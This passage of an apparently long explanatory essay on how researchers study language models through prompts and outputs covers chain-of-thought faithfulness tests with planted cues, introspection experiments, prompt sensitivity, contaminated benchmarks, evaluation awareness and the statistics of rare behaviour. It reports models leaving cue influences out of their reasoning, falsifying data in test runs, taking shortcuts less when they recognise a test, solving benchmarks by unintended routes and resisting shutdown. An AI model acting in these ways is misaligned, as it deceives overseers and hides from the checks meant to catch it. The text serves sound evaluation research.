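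An interpretationist can also answer the objection without examining a system's internals. We don't need to mention beliefs to predict a thermometer's readings, because the expansion of the liquid explains them all. Attributing beliefs is more useful when it lets us predict how a system will respond to new kinds of question, such as an offer of a bet, and we have no simpler explanation of those responses. A simpler explanation may still exist, since different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

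Interpretationism can also rule out some beliefs and desires. A desire to save lives should help us predict what a model does when lives depend on its work, but in Zhou and Ackerman's competitions it didn't. An interpretationist could accept the belief about kidney disease and reject the desire, or say that the model has a preference that applies only when someone asks it to choose. The definition doesn't specify how wide a range of behaviour the predictions have to cover.

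Researchers with white-box access could look in the activations for a quantity that follows *z* across all sixteen of Smolin and Wilder's questions. If changing that quantity shifted the screening decisions, the bets and the stated probabilities together, the evidence for a belief would no longer rest on prediction alone.

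## Can the model be asked why it answered as it did?

Instead of running an experiment, the bank could ask the model why it rejected the applicant. The model would answer at once, perhaps saying that his income was too low for the loan. A statement about the causes of one's own behaviour is called a self-report. If self-reports were reliable, they could save the bank hundreds of requests. But psychologists have tested people's self-reports for decades, and their results are a reason to be cautious about relying on the model's.

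### What people can report

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When people are asked why they did something, they may look for a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When the students later had to name a detergent, those who had seen this pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such tests, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. In another experiment, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times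 as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

People also reported influences that didn't exist. Students read a passage from a novel, either with or without its description of a baby's messy crib. The passage had the same emotional impact on both groups, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. This is good evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's explanation, because the second group had never experienced the description and must have relied on a general idea of what moves readers.

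On this account, self-reports will be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. That is of limited use to an experimenter, who most needs help with the implausible causes. But Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies had weaknesses. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and the passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The word pairs were also only one of several causes, so a student who said he liked the box may have been partly right.

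Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a test of individual explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the switches immediately, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned afterwards. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

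Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Independent raters judged the explanations for switched photographs to be as confident and detailed as those for photographs that had not been switched. A convincing explanation therefore does not prove that the person remembers the real reason. But a few participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so the real reason was not always lost.

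Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to Nisbett and Wilson that the reliability of people's reports depends on what researchers ask and when. People can report information they are attending to, for example by thinking aloud while they solve a problem. Their reports become unreliable when they are asked about something they never attended to, because they have to infer the answer. Ericsson and Simon also wouldn't take a report at face value. If someone merely agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals, many processes could have led her to say so. If she immediately names specific goals that fit the rest of her solution, her answer is harder to explain unless she remembers them.

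### Testing written reasoning with a planted cue

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This resembles thinking aloud, but the written reasoning also becomes part of the model's context and can affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this effect in 2023 by cutting Claude models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the answers depended on the reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

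Reasoning that affects the answer can still leave out something else that affected it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it discloses the factors that influenced the answer. To check this they need to know at least one of those factors, so they plant one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
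3. Keep the case only if the model changes its answer to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges that the professor's opinion played a part.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the right answers to the example questions in a pattern. The pattern influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of cue on models trained to reason at length. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

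Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's cues were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the two studies used different criteria for acknowledgement. The table shows how much the criteria affect the measured rate.

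| Cue for the wrong answer | Answers that changed to match it | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in a hidden answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
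| Someone obtained it without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most when the cue is a professor's opinion. Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the cue, while the other method accepted certain keywords as sufficient. A model that mentions the professor, dismisses his opinion and then reasons its way to his answer would pass the keyword test without acknowledging that the opinion influenced it.

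The test can also make models look less faithful than they are. Young ran each question once without a cue and once with each cue. When a model is unsure, any small change to the prompt may change its answer, and sometimes the new answer will match the cue by chance. The model then has no influence to acknowledge. Chance matches would make up a larger share of cases for weak cues, which may partly explain the 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier answer. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for such matches when they estimated how many students a word pair had influenced, by subtracting the number who gave the same answer without seeing the pair. Researchers could do something similar with a model by sampling each version of the question many times.

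A model's final answer may be much less informative than its reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them only to select an option, so the answers might have left out the cue because they were short. Either way, users who can't see the reasoning can't count on the final answer to disclose an influence.

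### Less obvious cues

Real influences are seldom as obvious as a professor's opinion in the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models questions on which groups such as liberals and conservatives might disagree, and added information about the user's outlook. One scenario concerned a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

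The researchers then looked at the answers that took the user's side and counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to him, which is a stricter standard than mentioning his views. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer his views. The gap between the message and tool rates ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap.

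The absolute rates are harder to interpret. Gema and colleagues included only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue, but a model that takes a position at random will sometimes agree with the user by chance, without having decided to, and would then have nothing to disclose. Their second judge model also gave higher disclosure rates for every model tested, though it reproduced the main differences.

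Other cues may not work at all. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports a very small test in which three models did arithmetic problems with a wrong answer presented as what other people believed. None of the models followed it in any of the 11 informative cases. Researchers can't measure whether a model discloses the influence of a cue that didn't affect its answer, so results about disclosure cover only the cases where the cue worked.

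Almost all these tests use cues that lead to wrong answers. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A high score with misleading cues may therefore be weak evidence that a model discloses ordinary influences.

Written reasoning can still help investigators find bad behaviour. Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that it can be highly informative even when it doesn't fully describe the computation. If a model writes that it will copy the answer key, investigators have a good lead, but they can't rule out copying just because the reasoning doesn't mention the key.

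### Can a model observe its own activations?

A model might fail to mention a cue because it has no access to what influenced its answer, or because it has access but leaves the cue out. Researchers study access by changing a model's activations and asking whether it noticed. They can compare its response with the exact change they made, a check they don't have for a person's thoughts.

In 2025, Lindsey, of Anthropic, told Claude models that he might inject a "thought". In some trials, he then added a pattern associated with a concept to their activations. The models sometimes reported the injection. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one.

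Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the models may have detected only that something was odd. They added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. A model that can observe its own activations should be able to distinguish this from an injection.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they could report only an injection or no injection, but they also reported injections when the researchers had changed only the prompt. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as an option, Llama performed near chance and mostly reported injections, while Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened. These results offer a simpler explanation of the models' earlier success, though they don't prove that the models can't introspect.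 Singh and colleagues add that even a model that passed the harder test might not be introspecting in a strong sense, since a simple mechanism that detects unusual activations could produce the same reports.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability to detect such changes in eight open-weight models. He compared trials where he altered the activations with sham trials where he didn't. The models' yes-or-no reports scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. Yet a probe trained on the activations could tell real changes from shams with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, and a model he had trained to report the changes got all 200 of its test trials right. The information was therefore present in the activations, but the ordinary models didn't use it in their yes-or-no reports. One of them, Qwen2.5 7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time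 but stated lower confidence after a real change, and this confidence scored 0.647 on the same scale.

Ferrara's models may have done worse at the simpler task because they were much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, with at most 15 billion weights. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the experiment on Lindsey's Claude model because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access. The question remains open for the strongest models.

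Detecting an injected pattern is also a different task from explaining a loan decision. Singh and colleagues describe a more encouraging study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions. The models could then report those weights accurately, and controls made it unlikely that they were inferring the weights from the question. They may have been recalling something they learned about themselves in training rather than observing the decision as they made it. That might be good enough for the bank, but the bank would have to measure the right weights, whereas Plunkett and colleagues knew them because they had chosen them.

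### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers also ask models to describe themselves more generally, often with personality questionnaires written for people. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models two of these questionnaires, which measure traits such as agreeableness and self-control, and then tested the models' behaviour. In one task, a card game, a model could turn over more cards to win more points at a growing risk of a penalty. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, learned that the user disagreed, and could change its answer.

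Training models to follow instructions made their questionnaire answers more stable, but the answers still didn't predict behaviour well. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. That is well above the 5% expected from chance, so the questionnaires may contain some information about behaviour. But 52% of the significant associations went in the direction that studies of people would suggest, when chance would give 50%. Someone who interpreted the scores as they would a person's would therefore often predict the opposite of what the model did.

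Han and colleagues also told the models to adopt an agreeable personality. The models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but they were no more likely to give in to a user who disagreed. Qwen3 235B, one of the largest models, did best, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction. Most of the others were indistinguishable from chance. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model gives in to users should still test that directly.

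### How to use a self-report

The psychologist Karl Lashley, whom Ericsson and Simon quote, wrote in 1923 that introspection "may make the preliminary survey" but that objective measurement must follow. This approach works well for language models too. A model's reasoning can suggest an explanation that a researcher wouldn't have thought of, as it did when Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini resisted shutdown. Some self-reports are also useful measurements. For example, models' stated probabilities of kidney disease were useful because they predicted the models' screening decisions, but this doesn't imply that a model can explain how it reached its estimate.

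If the bank's model gives the applicant's low income as its reason, the researcher can treat this as a hypothesis and test it by editing the income. A confirmed explanation may still be incomplete, so she should also change things the model didn't mention, including ones that seem implausible as causes, such as the order of the entries on the form. People's self-reports tend to miss such causes, and the models in the hotel experiment hardly ever mentioned list position.

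She can also test whether the model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Before making the edits, she asks it to predict how each one would affect its decision, and asks a different model to make the same predictions from the same application. If both predict equally well, the bank's model may be relying on general knowledge about lending.

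## When does the test itself produce the result?

A researcher who edits one part of a prompt and keeps the rest fixed can be fairly sure that her edit caused any change in the model's answers. But the size of the change, and sometimes its direction, can depend on what she kept fixed, such as the phrasing of the question, the format of the reply or the instructions that came before it. The experiment may also have appeared in the model's training data, or the model may recognise that it is being tested. For any of these reasons, what she finds in her test may not hold elsewhere.

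### Wording and answer format

The wording of a prompt can mislead a researcher in two ways. A model may change its answer when the prompt is paraphrased without changing its meaning, as some did when choosing between baby names, or it may give the same answer even when the meaning changes completely.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tests for the second fault. The researchers changed a few words in each of 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies, which altered the meaning but kept most of the text. Each of 374 people in the United States rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both sets.

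| Change to the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully", then "rightfully", convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly "neighbor", then "mosquito" | −2.36, then 1.22 | −3.47, then −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats", then "rats" | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |

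Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with people's on the original scenarios and 0.53 on the reworded ones, so a researcher who used only the originals might have concluded that it judged these actions much as people do. Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to text that looks similar rather than to text with a similar meaning. Two of the other models shifted more, by about 1.2 points, and all four are now old, so current models may well do better on these items. Still, someone who tried only paraphrases would have found GPT-4o-mini consistent, so a good design also includes edits that ought to change the answer.

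The format of the reply can matter as much as the wording of the question. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models play games that economists use to study people, such as one where a player decides how much money to share with another. The models either named any amount or picked one of 21 listed amounts. Listing the amounts significantly changed the choices in 11 of 20 comparisons.

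The same researchers gave the models 25 budgets to spend, in a test of consistency like the one with rice and beans. When they put all 25 questions in a single prompt, Qwen 2.5 7B's efficiency score fell from 0.980 to 0.739, while the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 barely changed. Wang and colleagues recommend using open-ended answers and asking each question separately. That makes sense for comparisons with people, but a shop's assistant has to pick from a list, so a list is a better way to test it.

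### Option order and labels

Some recent models still favour an option because of where it appears in a list. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Each of the 496 pairs appeared in both orders. Swapping the options reversed the choice in 18.8% of pairs for GPT-5.6 Terra, 19.8% for Gemma 4 31B, 43.8% for Qwen 3.8 27B and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.

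A model that answered at random would also reverse its choice about half the time, so these figures alone don't prove a bias towards one position. Yazan calculated a separate score, which is 0 if position makes no difference and 1 if the model always picks the option in the same position. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 and GPT-5.6 Terra 0.07, so Claude Sonnet 5's reversals were far from random.

Yazan counted a pair as a tie when the two orders gave conflicting answers. This prevents position from favouring any particular quality, but it also pulls every score towards 50%, so a model with a strong position bias will appear to have weaker preferences. The design can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the label, because the first option was always "A". To separate them, a researcher would have to assign the letters at random, independently of the order.

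### When the sensitivity is real

Whether an order effect is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a shop's AI assistant recommends a certain kettle 90% of the time when it is listed first and 40% of the time when it is listed second. The average over both orders is 65%, but if the shop always lists that kettle first, its customers get the recommendation 90% of the time. For this shop, list position is part of how the model decides, just like price.

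The effect is an artefact if it comes from a feature of the test that is absent in real use. Yazan switched off the models' reasoning and asked them to answer with a single letter. An assistant that reasons about each product before recommending one might be much less sensitive to order, but a researcher would have to test it that way to find out.

The same goes for wording. Shoppers phrase their requests in many ways, and if the badge on a kettle matters for some phrasings and not for others, the variation affects what they buy. It is a problem only for a researcher who wants one number for the badge's effect. But someone who claims that the model *prefers* one kettle has to explain why its choice varies. If the choice reverses whenever the order of the kettles does, there may be no preference to measure.

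### Experiments in the training data

Classic psychology tests can measure a model's memory rather than its reasoning, as Hagendorff and colleagues warned.

Binz and Schulz (2022) encountered this problem in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, where they gave the model twelve short problems from psychology. It solved six and gave answers typical of people on all twelve. In one problem, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, whereas most people choose A and 4.

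Small changes to the problems then led GPT-3 to give wrong answers. When Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. In another problem, they told it that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% green, then asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black. It answered 20%. They also gave it the puzzle about the prices of a bat and a ball, but wrote that the bat cost a dollar more than the *bat*. It still gave the usual wrong answer of 10 cents for the ball.

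Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3 had seen these problems or similar ones in training, but they couldn't check. A model that had memorised nothing but reasoned poorly might also fail the altered versions. Either way, the twelve human-like answers were weak evidence that GPT-3 reasoned as people do.

They then gave GPT-3 longer experiments in which a computer program wrote the text of each trial. One of these used more than 13,000 choices between gambles from a recent collection of problems. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, and it showed only three of six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in human choices.

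Writing new problems is one of the best protections against memorised answers, and using recent material also helps. OpenAI was concerned that its model GPT-6 Astra might have learned about old software vulnerabilities in training, which would inflate its scores on a hacking benchmark. It therefore built another version of the benchmark, labelled "June–August 2026".

A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, and found 11 more problems that a team of its agents had solved in unintended ways. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

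### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. But recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, for instance if it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model classified 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 of them from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, the newest from each developer scored highest.

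The identity of the model that wrote the text is a source of error in this measurement. It accounted for 11% of the variance in ratings, and all the models tended to rate text written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use. The scores also probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted, because they measure what it can do when asked.

Evaluators therefore also check whether a model's reasoning mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes results from Apollo Research. Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of runs at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of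 misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because the model recognised tests so often and there had been so little time to test it.

A researcher can find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by varying what the model believes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single task, and peralice calls the work tentative.

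Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which voiced awareness had little effect on behaviour.

A test can also make models behave worse than they do in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Hsu and Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings during programming tasks. All six respected them less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The difference seemed to depend on what the models guessed the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought they had to resist malicious instructions, presumably because they mistook the warning for such an instruction. The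 researchers matched tests to real cases only roughly, and the models that guessed wrongly may have differed in other ways.

This is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of, say, price sensitivity. A model that comes across an unguarded password can guess what the tester hopes it will do, but it can infer little about the tester's hopes from two kettles at different prices. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability, which fits this explanation.

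The price experiment has another advantage, because it compares two versions of the same test. If recognising the test makes a model 5 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kettle at either price, the measured effect of price stays the same. A test of conduct usually measures a single rate, such as how often the model lies, so the same shift would change the result by 5 points. But if a model treats the price experiment as a check on whether it pushes expensive products, it may give price more weight than it normally would, which would change the measured effect.

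One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra write that turn while another model simulated the software tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, which is well below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% in the original conversations.

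OpenAI also checked whether awareness could explain its main result, that Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When it left out the tasks where either model had voiced awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, too, thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

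Measuring how often a model recognises a test also doesn't show what difference that recognition makes. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, signs of awareness inside the model were linked to one of its choices in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

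### Personas and hidden instructions

Instructions at the start of the context can change a model's later choices, even when the instructions are unrelated to the question. Wang and colleagues told models to act as people of various ages, sexes, ethnic groups, education levels and occupations. These personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 35.7% of 280 comparisons in the economic games. Occupations had an effect more often (48.3%) than the other characteristics (26.3%). But none of the personas significantly changed how consistently the models spent their budgets, so a consistency check may not reveal that a persona has affected the results.

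Users of a commercial service may not know what the model has received besides their own messages. OpenAI trains Astra to apply stricter limits when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18, and to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. Another safeguard combines safety signals from different conversations. Two researchers who type the same question into their own accounts could therefore get different answers, particularly on sensitive subjects.

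A programming interface gives the researcher more control, because she can write the opening instructions herself and start every conversation from scratch. But to learn what the public sees, she has to use the consumer service and repeat the test from several accounts.

Even a short, bland instruction could affect the results. Yazan began the prompts by telling the models that there was no right answer and that "nothing is being scored". This may have been a sensible way to discourage them from treating the questions as an exam, but only a comparison without that instruction could show whether it changed the results.

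### Changes of version, routing and settings

A company can update a model without changing its name, and a service can split requests between models. Suppose a researcher tests a model on kettles without a badge on Monday and with one on Thursday. If the company updates the model on Wednesday, the effect of the update will look like an effect of the badge.

Updating a model can change a test's results a lot. In peralice's test, the rate of shortcuts without the line about a benchmark fell from 57% with Fable 5.1 to 34% with Fable 5.2, and the effect of adding the line grew from 4 points to 27. Anthropic gave those versions different names, but the effect of an unannounced update is harder to measure because outsiders don't know when to look for it.

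Even a developer's own comparisons can involve different versions of a model. OpenAI warns that the scores for older models in its Astra report may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. It also says readers should generally not compare scores across its reports, because its datasets and grading methods change. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra report, it corrected the model's results on a set of medical questions because it had set up the original test wrongly.

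"Default settings" is also an imprecise description, because defaults differ between models. When Wang and colleagues used each model's default temperature, it was 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Temperature made no difference to their measure of consistency, but it could matter in an experiment that counts how often a model gives each answer.

The researcher can request a dated version, such as GPT-4o-2024-11-20, where the company offers one. She should send the trials for all conditions in random order, so that an update to the model affects every condition equally, and repeat a few fixed prompts every day to detect changes. With an open-weight model, she can keep a copy.

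### What another team needs to repeat the experiment

Published studies often leave out details that another team would need. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 experiments on language models from leading journals and conferences, and only four reported how many answers were invalid. Invalid answers can be important evidence. If the bank's model declined to assess 2% of applicants from one postcode and 20% from another, a researcher who discarded those refusals as invalid would miss a large difference in treatment.

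Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to keep a precise record of every prompt, model version and setting. Together with the problems described above, that suggests a report should contain:

- the full text of every prompt, including the opening instructions, any earlier turns, and the rules for ordering and labelling the options
- the exact model version, the dates of the requests, and whether they went through a programming interface, a consumer app or another company's service
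- every setting, including the value of each default and whether the model reasoned before answering
- the number of trials in each condition, and which of them shared a conversation
- all the raw replies, with a count of refusals and unusable answers
- the rule for sorting the replies, or the model and prompt that did the sorting
- the analysis plan and the code
- for a test of conduct, how often the model recognised the test and how the researchers measured this, as Li and colleagues recommend.

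With this information, another team can repeat the experiment while the company keeps the model available. Once the model is withdrawn, they can still reanalyse the saved replies or send the same prompts to a newer model. If the newer model gives a different result, the original finding may still have been correct for the old one.

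## What can inputs and outputs not settle?

Suppose the bank's model never changes, doesn't recognise tests and treats every phrasing alike. A researcher who can only send it applications and read its decisions could still try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so she might miss something the model does rarely. And however many inputs she tried, several different mechanisms could have produced the outputs she saw. This is called underdetermination.

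### Rare behaviour

If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴.

No one can test a model on every possible prompt. Even a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would total only about 4 × 10²⁶. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves too many to test. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Even if only 10¹⁵ of them made sense, which Block calls an arbitrary guess, trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years.

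This matters less when the researcher only wants an average. A poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise in a country of 100 million as in one of 1 million. Similarly, 1,000 applications drawn at random give a good estimate of how often the model rejects applicants, however many applications are possible.

Rare behaviour is harder to find. Suppose the model does something dangerous once in 100,000 queries. The probability that 10,000 independent queries all miss it is

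(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

so the researcher would see nothing wrong about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, a service that handles ten million such queries a day would do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day.

We can also work out what she may conclude from a clean record. If the behaviour has probability *p* on each query, the probability of no occurrences in *n* queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one occurrence more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

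*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean queries, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true rate in this example. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, she would need about 300,000 clean queries.

The rule assumes that the queries are independent random draws from the population of inputs she wants to generalise about. Sending 100 prompts 100 times each doesn't satisfy this. If some prompts always trigger the behaviour and others never do, she has in effect tested only 100 cases, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. A clean record on test prompts is also weak evidence about real users if they write differently, and it gives no protection against someone searching for a prompt that makes the model misbehave.

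Random sampling is very unlikely to find a hidden trigger. If the model misbehaves only after one particular sequence of three tokens, about one random three-token sequence in 10¹⁴ will match it. The researcher needs a clue about where to look, which is one reason auditors want the weights or the training data.

### Finite experiments on machines

In 1956 Edward Moore studied a simpler version of the problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to another state, and its output depends on its current state. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but can't open the machine.

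Moore proved that after any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs but would behave differently in a further test. For example, one machine might always output 0, while another outputs 0 for its first 1,000 inputs and 1 for the 1,001st. An experiment with 1,000 inputs can't tell them apart. Seeing a 0 for the 1,001st input would rule out the second machine, but not a third that first outputs 1 for the 1,002nd.

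An experimenter can conclude more from the outputs if she knows the maximum number of states the machine could have. A machine needs about 1,000 states to count to 1,000, so if she knows that it has at most 50, she can rule out a machine that counts that high without waiting. Moore showed that a finite experiment is enough to identify a machine's behaviour if the number of states has a known limit and the machine can get from any state to any other. Her conclusions therefore depend on what she can assume about the machine's complexity.

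Moore also described a machine whose starting state no single experiment could always reveal, because the input that distinguishes some states erases the evidence needed to distinguish others. Someone testing a language model can usually avoid this problem by restarting the conversation.

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) gives an efficient method for identifying a machine that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects others. The learner can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string (a membership query). She can also propose a complete description of the machine (an equivalence query), and a "teacher" either confirms it or gives her a string for which it is wrong.

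Suppose the machine accepts strings with an even number of *a*'s, unless they contain *bbb*. The learner finds that it accepts *b* and *aa* but rejects *a* and *ab*. To work out which beginnings lead to the same state, she adds the same endings to each and compares the results. She then proposes a machine with two states, one for an even number of *a*'s and one for an odd number. The teacher replies with *bbb*, which her machine accepts but the real one rejects. She learns from this that there are more states and revises her proposal. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the teacher's counterexamples.

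A tester of language models has no such teacher. She can send an application and see the decision, which is much like a membership query, though she may have to repeat it because the output is random. But if she proposes that the model rejects everyone who earns less than $30,000 and ignores everything else, nobody, not even the developer, can confirm this or guarantee finding a counterexample if she's wrong. Membership queries alone can't identify a machine, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of answers.

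The method also requires a known alphabet and a target that some finite-state machine can recognise (*Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, Oxford lecture notes). A language model with a limited context arguably meets the second condition, because it has a finite number of possible contexts, but there are far too many contexts for a polynomial number of queries to be useful.

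But she can replace the teacher with random tests. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin compares equivalence queries with a weaker standard that only requires the learner to be approximately right with high probability. If the researcher fixes her description before testing and it correctly predicts 3,000 random decisions, the 3/*n* rule gives her 95% confidence that it is wrong about at most one in 1,000 decisions drawn the same way. It could still be wrong about every applicant in an unusual group.

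### Different mechanisms, same outputs

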